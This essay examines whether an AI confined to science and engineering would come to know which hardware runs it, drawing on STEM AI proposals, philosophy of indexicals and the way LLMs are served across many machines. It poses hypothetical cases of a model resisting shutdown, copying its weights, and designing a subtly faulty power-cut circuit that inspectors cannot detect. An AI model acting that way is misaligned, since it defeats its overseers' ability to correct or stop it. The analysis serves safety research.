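# Generic knowledge about computers and self-locating knowledge of one's own hardware

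## Confining an AI system to science, and why its own hardware is a problem case

An AI system can know a great deal about how computers work without knowing which computer is running it. Suppose a company trains a model to improve chip designs, and an engineer asks it to reduce the power drawn by the multiplication circuits in a certain accelerator. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. The model needs to know how the multiplication circuits switch, how much heat they give off and how much rounding error the work can tolerate. The data centre that runs the model is full of accelerators of this type, but the engineer does not mention this, and the model can produce a good design without knowing it. A model that worked it out anyway would have gained some self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of who,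 where or when one is. The example is close to real practice, since Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already worked on circuits for Google's own accelerators.

An older idea in AI safety is to make a powerful system safe by letting it think only about science and mathematics. This idea raises two questions. Must a system skilled in hardware engineering acquire self-locating knowledge of its own hardware? If not, can a developer keep the system from acquiring that knowledge by withholding the facts about where, and on what machines, it runs?

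A trained model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which the training process has adjusted until the model's outputs are good. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators, which combine them with an input through a long series of multiplications and additions and return an output. Whenever a model runs, then, some physical machine is doing the arithmetic.

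### The STEM AI proposal

One proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) is STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network represents from its internal activity, to check that the model represents nothing outside this sandbox. The purpose is to keep the model from representing human beings, because a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour is much less able to trick its supervisors. Such a system might still solve problems in protein folding or nanotechnology.

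Hubinger had serious doubts about STEM AI. He asked of every proposal whether people would like the result if a model pursued its training objective as well as possible, and for STEM AI he thought the answer was probably no. He wrote that, in the limit, the best such systems would likely be malign, because they would have "convergent instrumental goals" (intermediate goals that help with almost any final one) that put them at odds with humans. Even if its objective were as harmless as proving theorems, a strong enough optimiser would benefit from having more computing power and from not being switched off.

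The sandbox is supposed to keep a real system away from that limit by preventing it from ever considering the outside world. Hubinger also saw a gap here, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create other models, which might consider things outside it. He thought extending a safety guarantee from a model to the models it produces is hard under any scheme, but especially under this one.

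Hubinger suggested two remedies, both for mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, possibly a different one from the training objective. Developers could try to prevent such search entirely, or allow it only if it is myopic, meaning that the model chooses its output by some fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. He hoped that either condition would be easier to enforce in a system that doesn't model humans, since a system that models agents is more likely to become agent-like itself.

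STEM AI was the only one of the eleven proposals that could not help align later systems, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. Hubinger worried that it would produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build, without matching progress in making that AI safe. A reader commenting on the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* conjectured that useful science needs a human perspective, so a STEM system would either model humans after all or be bad at science. The leading science systems of 2026 are general models trained on all kinds of human writing, rather than models confined to science.

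Hubinger does not discuss the system's own hardware, but a sandbox defined by subject does not clearly exclude it. Such a sandbox excludes knowledge of people because human psychology is not a topic in physics or circuit design. Computers do fall within these subjects. A chip is patterned silicon whose timing follows from semiconductor physics, and engineers study memory errors as they study metal fatigue. A model confined to science and engineering may therefore learn all of this, down to the details of the exact type of accelerator that runs it. Hubinger wrote of *abstract* problems, and a question about one rack in one building is not abstract, so it is fair to read the sandbox as excluding knowledge of particular machines. The model would still have a thorough knowledge of the type, including how a device of that type behaves when it is working and when it is failing.

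### The case for leaving humans out

The argument for AI systems that do not model people is older than the name STEM AI. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. If the AI knows little about human judgement, people's approval of the design is decent evidence that it is good. Their approval is weaker evidence if the AI models the people inspecting the design, because it may have fitted the design to what they like to see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this the loss of an independent audit. They also argue that an implementation error is likely to do more damage in a system whose behaviour depends on knowledge of human preferences, and that a good psychological model makes it easier for a system to hide activity from people or manipulate them.

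They acknowledged that it is unclear how to specify useful tasks to a system that has no idea what people want, and that even a very abstract task, such as a puzzle, carries some information about whoever composed it. A chip-design problem must likewise reflect the needs and manufacturing methods of the firm that set it.

By 2021, when Scott Garrabrant debated the matter with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, the main reason had shifted to what overseers can detect. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. He therefore thought it better to forbid all thinking about people, because overseers would have a better chance of detecting it.

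Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but doubted most of the rest. In 2019 Shah had objected that the most useful systems are those that take in the most information about what humans want, and that such systems can model humans. In the later exchange Shah added that learning to reason without human guidance would need something like an evolutionary process, which looks far harder than learning from people. Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than a human would be safer if it were ignorant of people, but said that a system without any such limit on its ability might not stay ignorant. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, where it would find humans and could quickly learn about them.

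Garrabrant replied that nobody should run such a system forever and that it would be a stage on the way to something better. Shah conceded that some standard safety methods add human modelling to tasks that could otherwise do without it, because feedback on how a system reaches its answers passes on more information about people than feedback on the answers alone. In the end, both thought a science-only system would probably not work out. Garrabrant wanted it studied because the alternatives also looked bad. Shah estimated offhand that the route through human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

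Neither Garrabrant nor Shah was discussing hardware, and Shah's argument applies to it better than Garrabrant's. Garrabrant's argument needs a forbidden subject that overseers can recognise, and for hardware there is none. A tool that raised an alarm whenever a model represented an accelerator would go off constantly in a model that designs accelerators. Overseers would have to detect a connection between the system's representation of a machine and its representation of itself, which is a much more specific target. Shah's worry about scale applies more strongly to hardware, because a system seeking resources would otherwise have to go looking for people, while one that designs hardware is already studying one of the resources most useful to it.

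### Why it matters whether a system can locate itself

Suppose a maintenance record lists the machine in rack 12 for shutdown on Tuesday. A model that has read the record knows a fact about a machine. If the model also learns that it is running on that machine, it can infer that its own work will stop on Tuesday, even though its engineering knowledge is the same as before. If it has an objective that extends beyond Tuesday, it now has a reason to delay the shutdown or get its weights copied elsewhere.

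Researchers treat this as part of situational awareness, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides into knowledge of oneself, recognition of one's circumstances (such as whether one is in a test or in real use) and the ability to act on both. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) describe an inference with the same structure as the one about rack 12. A system reasons that developers retrain or hold back systems that fail safety evaluations, that its current conversation looks like a safety evaluation, and that failing could therefore lead to its being modified. Sahoo and colleagues rank situational awareness in five levels and place reasoning about one's own future existence at the fourth, where they expect strategic behaviour to begin.

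Sahoo and colleagues also argue that no general method can improve reasoning about the outside world while guaranteeing that reasoning about oneself stays the same, since the same rules of valid inference apply to chemistry and to self-reference. If they are right, a STEM system acquires these rules whether or not its developers want it to. But their theorem assumes that the system already holds some premises about itself. They consider this assumption established for the leading language models. The designers of a confined system would try to keep it from holding such premises, so the theorem does not settle the case of a model that starts without them.

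*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) is the most direct attempt to base safety on the absence of self-location. Byrnes imagines a system that predicts data about the world but gives its own physical machine no special status in its world model. It might learn from news reports that a supercomputer in Mexico is running a new AI project, but it would not conclude that the project is "me", even if it was. Byrnes reasons that a system can steer the world through its outputs only if it knows what it is doing and what follows from that. Without the knowledge of what it is doing, self-preservation and deception seem to disappear too.

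Commenters replied that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system, or how to tell in advance whether a given system is one. A system often predicts better if it knows that it affects the world, so training for good prediction may favour the knowledge that Byrnes wants to exclude. One commenter offered evolution as a counterexample to the safety claim itself, because evolution has no knowledge of itself but still produces something that looks like self-preservation. The objection about building and checking such systems seems to me stronger in practice, because it holds even if Byrnes is right about what self-unawareness would achieve.

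Even detailed information about hardware does not automatically supply the missing premise that the hardware is the system's own. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses AIXI, an idealised learning agent whose design treats it as standing outside the world it studies. Bensinger imagines a scanner that reads the transistors of a computable version of the agent and reports their states to it. The agent could learn to model its own circuits accurately and still not recognise that it could suffer serious damage to them. This is one theoretical design, and a model trained on human writing may behave quite differently. But the example shows that an agent that cannot see its machine as its own has no reason to take care of it.

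Self-locating knowledge is also only part of the danger. A program with the sentence "I am running on this computer" in its memory would still need an objective and some means of acting to be an agent. Some worrying behaviour doesn't depend on knowledge of hardware, since a model can recognise a test and behave well for its duration without knowing what chip it runs on. Current models do seem to know little about their own hardware. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that models showed no spontaneous awareness of running at reduced numerical precision.

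Hardware engineering is a special case because the work can include the means of controlling the AI system. Suppose a model is asked to design the circuit that lets an operator cut the power to an accelerator. A model with only generic hardware knowledge would treat this as a problem of switching and fault tolerance, and would consider a circuit that sometimes fails to cut the power a worse design. But a model would have a reason to prefer the faulty circuit if it knew that it ran on accelerators of this type and had an objective it could not pursue with the power off. It would not need to know which individual chip it was running on. An inspector who saw only a sound-looking design could not easily tell which of the two models had produced it.

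## Knowing about chips, knowing about one chip, and knowing which chip is one's own

The model with a reason to weaken the cut-off circuit differed from the harmless one only in its objective and in knowing what hardware it ran on. Knowing what hardware one runs on is easy to confuse with knowing about hardware in detail, and telling them apart requires three definitions.

*Generic hardware knowledge* is knowledge of how kinds of device behave. An example is knowing that a failing memory bank (a block of storage cells with shared wiring) returns some wrong numbers, and that the errors spread into every later step that uses those numbers. *Knowledge of a particular device* is knowledge about one identified machine, described from outside, such as "the machine in rack 12 has a faulty memory bank". *Self-locating knowledge* of hardware is a system's knowledge that a particular device is the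 one running it.

Suppose a model is calculating the loads on a bridge, and a single machine, in rack 12, does all its computing. At first the model has only generic knowledge of hardware. It could design an error-correcting memory, or explain to a student why a faulty memory bank ruins a long calculation. Then it reads in a maintenance log that the machine in rack 12 has a faulty memory bank. It can now order a replacement part, tell the scheduling software to send new jobs elsewhere, and warn anyone who relies on results from rack 12. It may do all this and still continue the bridge calculation without rechecking its own figures. Finally it learns that it is running on the machine in rack 12. It stops, treats its intermediate results as suspect, and recalculates them or asks for a run on another machine.

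| Kind of knowledge | What the model knows | An action it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Failing memory banks corrupt stored numbers | Adding error correction to a new chip design |
| Of a particular device | The machine in rack 12 has a faulty bank | Ordering a part for rack 12 and sending new jobs elsewhere |
| Self-locating | The machine in rack 12 is computing me | Repeating its own bridge calculation because of the log |

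The log gives a model a reason to recheck its figures only if the model also accepts a linking premise, namely that a given record or signal concerns the machine running the model. It might still recheck them for another reason, such as a total that doesn't add up.

### Facts about oneself that one does not recognise

Knowledge of a particular device can be mistaken for self-locating knowledge when the device happens to be one's own. If a model reads a log reporting faulty memory in the machine that runs it, the model learns something about its own hardware. But it would be misleading for an observer who knows which machine runs the model to say that the model knows its own memory is faulty, because the model would have behaved the same way if the log had been about another machine.

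The philosopher John Perry gives an everyday example in *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023). A library posts the card numbers of its worst borrowers, and a reader is amazed at how often one cardholder returns books late, not realising that the number is his own. He has learned a fact about himself by a method that people normally use to learn about others, and more facts of the same sort would not help him recognise himself. Likewise, the maintenance log could add the machine's serial number, its temperature and the name of the model running on it, but a model that did not know its own name still could not tell that the log described its own machine.

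Perry also describes the reverse case. Elwood Fritchey, a soldier with amnesia, lies in a military hospital and reads a list of the men who fought in a recent battle. He learns that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska, but doesn't know where he himself was born. Yet when a nurse brings food, he knows that he is the one who is hungry and that the food should go into his own mouth. A model could be in Elwood's position. If errors kept building up in its arithmetic, it might conclude that the machine running it had a fault, without knowing that this machine stood in rack 12. So the three kinds of knowledge don't have to be acquired in order, and a system can have some knowledge of itself while knowing nothing about any machine by name or place.

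### The arguments from ignorance

On a traditional philosophical view, a belief relates a believer to a proposition, which has the same truth value for everyone in a given world. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Egan and Titelbaum, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) calls this the Simple Picture. If this picture is correct, a model that knew every fact about a data centre would have nothing left to learn about its own place there.

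*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) gives the best-known case against the Simple Picture. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He came to believe "I am making a mess", so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that earlier belief cannot explain why he stopped.

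The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry called it essential because the explanation of why he stopped fails when a name or description of him replaces it. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains his behavior only if we assume he also believed he was John Perry. Perry shows how much the explanation depends on this assumption by replacing his own name with de Gaulle's. A man who came to believe that de Gaulle was making a mess, and who believed that he was de Gaulle, would have stopped too.

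A more detailed description would not remove the need for a belief about oneself. Suppose Perry thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might also be wrong, because he had shaved that morning and gone to a different supermarket, but "I am making a mess" would still be true. A model's description of its own location could become outdated in the same way. If technicians moved its machine from rack 12 to rack 14 overnight, "the machine in rack 12 has a faulty bank" would become false, but "the machine computing me has a faulty bank" would still be true.

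A model could also observe its own hardware without knowing that the hardware is its own. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack and does not recognise himself. He points at the man, says correctly that the man is making a mess, and speeds up to catch him. A live feed of error counts from rack 12, or the transistor scanner that Bensinger imagined for AIXI, could leave a model in the same position.

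Perry (1977) had already made the point about ignorance in *Frege on Demonstratives*, with the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he does not know who or where he is until he is ready to say that this place is aisle five, floor six, and that he is Rudolf Lingens. He may have all the relevant knowledge of the kind that books contain, but he is still ignorant of something, so some knowledge is of another kind.

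One objection is that an ordinary fact could solve Lingens's problem. He presumably knows that he is a bearded man in a plaid shirt reading a certain biography, so he could work out where he is if a book told him that the only such man was on the sixth floor. Perry's defenders reply that this fact helps only because Lingens already believes that *he himself* is that man. Egan and Titelbaum see some merit in this reply but think it weakens the argument, because it asserts the theory that the example was supposed to support independently. To avoid the objection, a philosopher must remove every description that the subject takes to fit only himself, which makes the case very strange.

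Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) describes two gods who inhabit one world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

1. Each god knows every proposition that is true in their world.
2. Neither god knows which of the two he is, and this is a real gap in his knowledge.
3. By the first premise, no true proposition remains that could fill the gap.
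4. Therefore what each god lacks is not knowledge of a proposition.

The argument depends on whether the two premises can both be true. Lewis thinks they can, and suggests that the gods may see every part of their world equally well, so that neither can tell where he is looking from. An opponent could deny that the gods know everything. Perhaps there is a second world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have swapped places, and each god simply does not know which world is actual. Lewis replies that a god could know he lives in the first world and still not know which of its two mountains he is on.

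The case is more realistic for software. Suppose an operator runs two copies of the bridge model, one in rack 12 and one in rack 13, on identical input that includes a complete inventory of the building. Each copy knows that one of them runs in each rack. But it can distinguish the two copies only by their racks, and it doesn't know which rack it is in.

### The argument from difference

Egan and Titelbaum prefer a second argument because it works with ordinary cases. Two hikers, John and David, both believe that a bear is attacking John and not David. John curls up, and David runs for help. The premises are that the two differ in some belief that matters to their behaviour, and that they agree on all the relevant propositions. It follows that some differences in belief are not differences in which propositions people believe.

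The hikers example also works with the two copies of the bridge model, if each copy now knows which rack it is in. Both read that the machine in rack 12 has a faulty bank. The copy in rack 12 repeats its calculation, while the copy in rack 13 carries on and sends a warning. Neither the log nor their shared beliefs about the building explain the difference. The first premise is the most open to doubt, and sceptics attack it on the ground that the two copies might act differently for some reason other than a difference in belief.

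In a companion case from Perry, David Hume sits in his study and thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", and he is right. A madman named Heimson, who believes he is Hume, thinks the same words and is wrong. If they believed the same proposition about the world they share, both would be right or both would be wrong. Suppose the copy in rack 13 mistakenly believes that it is in rack 12. It will repeat its calculation just as the other copy does, although its own memory is sound. A false self-locating belief leads a system to act as self-locating knowledge would, so a developer worried that a model may resist its own shutdown has to consider both.

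Time raises the same problem as place. In Perry's example, a professor believes all morning that a department meeting starts at noon, but he sits still in his office and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Similarly, a model may know that it runs on rack 12 and when technicians will switch that rack off, but not how soon that is, because it doesn't know the current time.

### What the model gains, according to Lewis and Perry

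Lewis and Perry agreed that the Simple Picture fails but disagreed about how to repair it. In the Simple Picture, what someone believes is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways for everything to be. Lewis replaced this set with a property that the believer ascribes to himself. An equivalent formulation uses centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and time in it, written ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩. The property of being hungry corresponds to the set of all triples in which *i* is hungry at *t* in *w*.

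A small model of rack 12 makes the idea concrete. Hold the time fixed, and suppose there are only two possible worlds, *w*₁ in which the bank in rack 12 is faulty and *w*₀ in which it is sound. In each world copy *a* runs in rack 12 and copy *b* in rack 13. A copy that knows neither which world is actual nor which copy it is faces four possibilities:

⟨*w*₁, *a*⟩, ⟨*w*₁, *b*⟩, ⟨*w*₀, *a*⟩, ⟨*w*₀, *b*⟩

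Reading the log removes the last two and leaves ⟨*w*₁, *a*⟩ and ⟨*w*₁, *b*⟩. The copy now knows which world it is in but not whether its own memory is faulty. Learning that it runs in rack 12 removes ⟨*w*₁, *b*⟩ and leaves only ⟨*w*₁, *a*⟩, in which the machine running the copy has the fault. The copy would reach the same conclusion if it learned its rack first and heard of the fault later.

The log rules out whole possible worlds, as does generic hardware knowledge, which rules out worlds where memory fails in some other way. The linking premise keeps each world but rules out one of its two inhabitants. Knowledge of a particular device therefore belongs with generic hardware knowledge, however closely it seems to concern the model. This fits Lewis's treatment of Lingens, who can learn from books what sort of world he lives in. He can use them to work out where he is only in combination with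 something already self-locating, such as his awareness of what he sees around him. Whether a model has anything comparable is a question for later.

Lewis also denied that knowledge without self-location is defective. A portable map has no dot marking its own position, but it can still represent the countryside accurately. On this account, a model's picture of the data centre can be accurate in every detail without showing where the model itself is running.

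Holton (2005) separates two moves that Lewis makes together. Lewis replaces propositions with properties, and he takes self-ascription as the basic relation between a believer and what they believe. The second move matters as much as the first, because a model might correctly attribute the property of being computed in rack 12 to some other program. The belief is self-locating only when the model attributes that property to itself.

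Perry keeps propositions as the objects of belief but distinguishes what someone believes from the belief state by which he believes it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, and that state leads each of them to look in his own cart. But each believes a different proposition, because each belief is about a different shopper. One can treat a belief state as a rule that takes the believer's situation as input and returns a proposition. The state "the machine computing me has a faulty bank" returns a true proposition about rack 12 when the copy running there is in that state, and a false one about rack 13 when the copy running there is.

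On Perry's view, the bridge model need not learn any new proposition at the last stage. It already believed, because of the log, that a certain machine had a fault. Now it believes the same thing about the same machine in a different way, and believing it this way leads it to recheck its work. On Lewis's view, the model has acquired a belief with new content.

The choice between them makes little difference to an overseer, because on both accounts a list of the facts the model accepts about rack 12 would look the same before and after. Perry gives the example of a true-or-false exam for lost campers. A camper's answer to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" shows where he thinks he is, but his answer to "Mount Tallac is higher than the Maggie Peaks" does not. A test of self-location in a model would need questions like the one about Gilmore Lake. Even then, the answers may not show where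 the model thinks it is, because Perry offers readiness to utter the sentence as a criterion for sincere and articulate adults, and a language model can produce a sentence about itself merely because such sentences are common in its training text.

### Sceptics about self-location

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language, agrees that people can be ignorant of where they are, but holds that this is always ignorance of some ordinary fact about the world. Schwarz (2015) explains in *Stalnaker on self-location II* that, on this account, if Lingens mistakes himself for another man, Gustav Lauben, and says "I am sad", he expresses the belief that the person producing *this very utterance* is sad. Utterances and thoughts are particular events, and even two thoughts that are otherwise exactly alike are separate events in different locations. The bridge model's question then becomes whether this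 computation is taking place in rack 12, which is an ordinary fact that an operator could also know.

Schwarz has two main objections. The first is that if no one is ever ignorant of his place within a fully specified world, then even an agent with no information must already know exactly where it would be if the world were a certain way. Schwarz finds this plainly wrong. The second is that the account doesn't explain action. Suppose two people want to meet, and both know that to do so one must turn left and the other right. They have the same beliefs about the world and the same desires, but they do different things. Stalnaker does keep a marked individual in each world to link the believer to the world as he takes it to be, but he hardly discusses how such links would explain a choice.

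The translation also raises a difficulty specific to hardware. The model has to single out *this* computation, and a log isn't enough for that. If the log lists job 4471 as running in rack 12, the model still needs to know that job 4471 is this one. Stalnaker may be right that the missing fact is an ordinary one, but a model could read many records without learning it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a more radical attack in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), arguing that the whole topic is an illusion. Their first argument, versions of which Ofra Magidor and Ruth Millikan also make, is that Perry rediscovered a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege had raised about names. Cappelen and Dever retell the supermarket story with a shopper who wants to tell Clark Kent that he is making a mess, but keeps walking past Superman. When the shopper realises that they are the same man, he stops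 searching and speaks to Superman. His behaviour changes because he connects two names for one person, and explaining the change doesn't require the word "I". Similarly, a model that reads about a fault in the machine with a certain serial number, but does not know that this machine is in rack 12, cannot direct the technician to the right rack.

Egan and Titelbaum reply that this may show that self-location needs no new theory of propositions, but it does not show that there are no self-locating beliefs. Even if every belief presents its object in some particular way, thinking of a thing as oneself differs from thinking of it by name, by description or by pointing. They respond similarly to an argument by Millikan, who imagines creatures each with a private name that it uses only for itself. Such creatures would have no indexicals, but they would still have self-locating thoughts. If Millikan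 is right, failing to find something that corresponds to the word "I" in a model's internal activity would not rule out self-location.

Cappelen and Dever's second argument, which builds on suggestions by Magidor, bears directly on action. They describe a god who closes a door just by thinking "the door is closed", without representing itself at all. They explain differences in behaviour among lesser beings by differences in ability. When Mike's trousers are on fire, Mike and his friend Andy both believe this, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike rolls and Andy does not, because only Mike can directly make Mike roll. Similarly, both copies of the bridge model may want the calculation in rack 12 repeated, but only the copy in rack 12 can directly repeat it.

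This greatly weakens the argument from difference, but it does less well with a single agent whose behaviour changes. Perry could have reached into his cart at any time during the chase. The bridge model could have repeated its figures as soon as it had read the log. Neither gained an ability when its behaviour changed. Cappelen and Dever can answer that each agent connected two ways of picking out one thing, as in the Superman story. But then the change is explained by that connection rather than by ability, and the connection is what others call self-location.

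Perry's defenders could fall back on the claim that self-locating attitudes may be essential for human beings, whatever is true of gods. Egan and Titelbaum raise the possibility that people are built in a way that makes them unable to act intentionally without such attitudes. This defence does not extend to AI systems, because they are built differently and have a different history. Whether a given model acts on self-locating beliefs is an empirical question about that model.

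### Perry's reply

In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry complains that critics have attacked a claim he did not make. In his new example, Jane tells Fred that her committee meeting starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, says "The meeting starts now", and rushes out of the office. Both sentences name the same time, but only the one with "now" lets Fred understand why she is leaving. Perry meant that the indexical is essential for conveying that information, not that Jane needed a mental counterpart of "now" before she could get up.

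Perry says that thought and action are *efficient*, meaning that one design serves many individuals in many places. Anyone with a full mug of beer in front of him can drink from it by making the same movements, and each drinker gets his own beer without needing an inner word for "me" to direct his arm. Some computer hardware is efficient in this way. Error-correcting memory uses the same circuit in every machine, and the circuit repairs the local bits without any record of which machine it is in. This is not self-locating knowledge in the sense defined above, because nothing in the circuit identifies a device as the one running the system. Similarly, a model could be trained to repeat any calculation whose totals disagree, which would protect it against a faulty memory bank it knew nothing about.

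De Ponte argues in *Demystifying the Myth* that this makes indexicals part of what needs explaining, and that the explanation lies in the difference between what one believes and how one believes it. De Ponte adds that Magidor's argument targets Lewis's theory of self-ascription and deals with Perry only in a footnote. De Ponte is a committed defender of Perry and calls Perry's reply to Cappelen and Dever devastating, which seems too strong, since the reply gives up the claim that many readers thought most exciting. But one point de Ponte takes from Perry is hard to answer. The Superman story imitates only cases in which someone believes one thing in two ways. It has no counterpart for Hume and Heimson, who believe different things in the same way. Cappelen and Dever set that case aside as irrelevant, but it matters for software, where an operator can start a thousand copies in the same state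 on a thousand machines.

### What is left if the sceptics are right

The distinction between generic hardware knowledge and knowledge of a particular device holds regardless of how this debate is resolved, because it does not depend on indexicals. Nobody in the debate denies that knowing how memory fails is different from knowing that a particular memory bank has failed.

The distinction between knowledge of a particular device and self-locating knowledge also survives the sceptics' arguments, in a simpler form. If Stalnaker is right, it separates two ordinary facts, that the machine in rack 12 has a fault and that this computation is taking place there. If Cappelen, Dever and Magidor are right, the linking premise is an identity like "Superman is Clark Kent", and people are often ignorant of identities. On either view, a model can know everything in the maintenance log without connecting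 it with itself. The sceptics would reject only the claim that the missing knowledge is of a special kind that no impersonal description of the world could contain.

Cappelen and Dever's second argument is stronger against a different claim, that a system without self-locating knowledge cannot act to protect itself. Suppose the bridge model's objective is for the job in rack 12 to finish, and it reads that technicians will shut the rack down on Tuesday. It has a reason to ask for a delay, and if it gets one, it will prolong its own running without knowing it. Perry and Lewis could accept this example as easily as the sceptics. But the example requires an objective that already concerns rack 12, and few objectives do. A model that knows it is running in rack 12 would have a reason to ask for a delay if it had any objective that extends beyond Tuesday.

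## What "my own hardware" refers to for a model served on many machines

The bridge model ran alone on one machine, so its belief "the machine in rack 12 is computing me" was true for as long as that machine did its arithmetic. Companies run large language models on many machines at once, and the machine that handles a conversation can change from one minute to the next. Whether such a belief is true then depends on when the model holds it and on what "me" refers to. A centred world has an individual marked in it, but we still have to decide which of several candidates to mark.

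### How companies serve a large model

An operator copies a model's weights to many machines. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company ran its Claude models in 2025 on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers could reach the models through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. The question "What type of chip does Claude run on?" therefore had three correct answers.

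Each copy was also too large for one chip, so engineers divided it across "tens of chips or more". Even the last step in producing a token (a word or piece of a word), ranking the possible tokens by probability, combined data from several chips. For a model divided this way, "This chip is computing me" can mean at most that the chip does a share of the work.

A group of chips rarely works for one user at a time, because expensive processors would sit idle while that user typed. In a post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Derek Shiller compares a server to an agency of identical writers. A customer sends in a line of a script, and whichever writer is free adds the next line. While writing it, the writer may add ten words to other customers' scripts for each word of this one. Shiller describes many of the technical details as an educated guess, but OpenAI confirms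 in its documentation that the machine can change between requests.

That documentation concerns stored intermediate results, which are numbers called keys and values that a model computes for each token and uses when it processes later ones. A server that keeps them doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at the next turn. According to OpenAI's prompt caching guide, individual machines hold these results, and a request can reuse them only if it reaches a machine that has them. Routing also depends on how busy each machine is. On older models, a developer can attach a cache key that helps keep related requests together but doesn't tie them to one machine. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives a limit of roughly fifteen requests a minute for each combination of opening text and cache key, and requests above that limit go to other machines. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky", so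 a follow-up message usually went to the server that had handled the previous one.

The hardware can even change in the middle of a reply. Lockwood's *LLM inferencing* describes systems in which one set of GPUs processes the prompt and another generates the answer, because the two jobs have different bottlenecks.

### Four candidates for "me"

The table compares four things a served model's "me" might refer to. A forward pass is a single run through the network, which produces one new token.

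| Candidate for "me" | Devices that compute it | How long this stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every group of chips running a copy | Until the operator adds or removes a copy |
| One running copy | One group of chips | Until the operator stops or moves the copy |
| One conversation | Whichever groups handle its turns, and none between turns | Often only for one turn |
| One forward pass | One group of chips | A fraction of a second |

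If "me" refers to the weights, "the machine in rack 12 is computing me" is true, but the same is true of every other machine that serves the model, and switching off rack 12 would not end "me". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers rejects the view that we are talking to the weights. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), report his reasons: a model in this sense is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single description fits it.

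A running copy of a model has a definite location, which it may keep for a long time, but it handles many conversations at once. A user in one conversation may tell it that it runs in rack 12, but it cannot use that information in another conversation where no one has told it. It is hard to say whether the copy as a whole knows where it is.

In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), Shiller asks what happens when a GPU cluster interweaves the computation behind one chat with many others, if that computation would produce a conscious mind when run alone. Shiller describes two coherent answers, that the cluster can hold many interwoven minds or at most one, and sees no clear way to decide between them. If it can hold many, hundreds of conversations could each correctly believe "this cluster is computing me", but the belief would not distinguish any of them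 from the rest. Shiller discusses a stricter definition in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, under which a computational system needs components allocated primarily to it. A conversation on a shared cluster would apparently fail that test, and so would have no hardware of its own to locate.

Chalmers prefers the view that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a conversation. In his example, one turn runs in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, so a user who was talking to hardware would be talking to three different things. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison to an Amazon shopping cart, which is one real thing that a customer can use even though machines around the world implement it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers attends mostly to the mechanics and neglects experience, but a question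 about hardware is about the mechanics.

If Chalmers is right, a statement about where a conversation is running can be true at one turn and false at the next, because the conversation may have moved to another machine. The earlier statement stays in the transcript, which may contain no sign of the move.

Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to a new server, operators usually have that server recompute the stored keys and values from the transcript, because transferring them is resource-intensive. If the new server runs the same model, the results are almost identical. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that it had planned to end the line with "rabbit" before starting it. A second server running the same model would recreate that plan, but a different model taking over halfway through the line might plan to end it with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin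 therefore think that a change of model produces a new mind, whereas Chalmers allows one conversational thread to continue across models.

They leave open whether a change of server interrupts one individual or replaces it with a successor. On both readings, the earlier belief "I am running in rack 12" is false of what is running now. It is an individual's outdated belief about itself on the first reading, and a predecessor's belief about the predecessor on the second.

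The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to the next, which he considers too little for a lasting mind. If "me" refers to one forward pass, it has a precise location, but writing "I am running in rack 12" takes several passes, so no single "me" would write the whole sentence. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored keys and values form a much richer connection between passes. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicting the token after the first hundred draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. Keeling and Street (2026) also answer Birch by arguing that a character can persist in a conversation even when several running copies produce it together.

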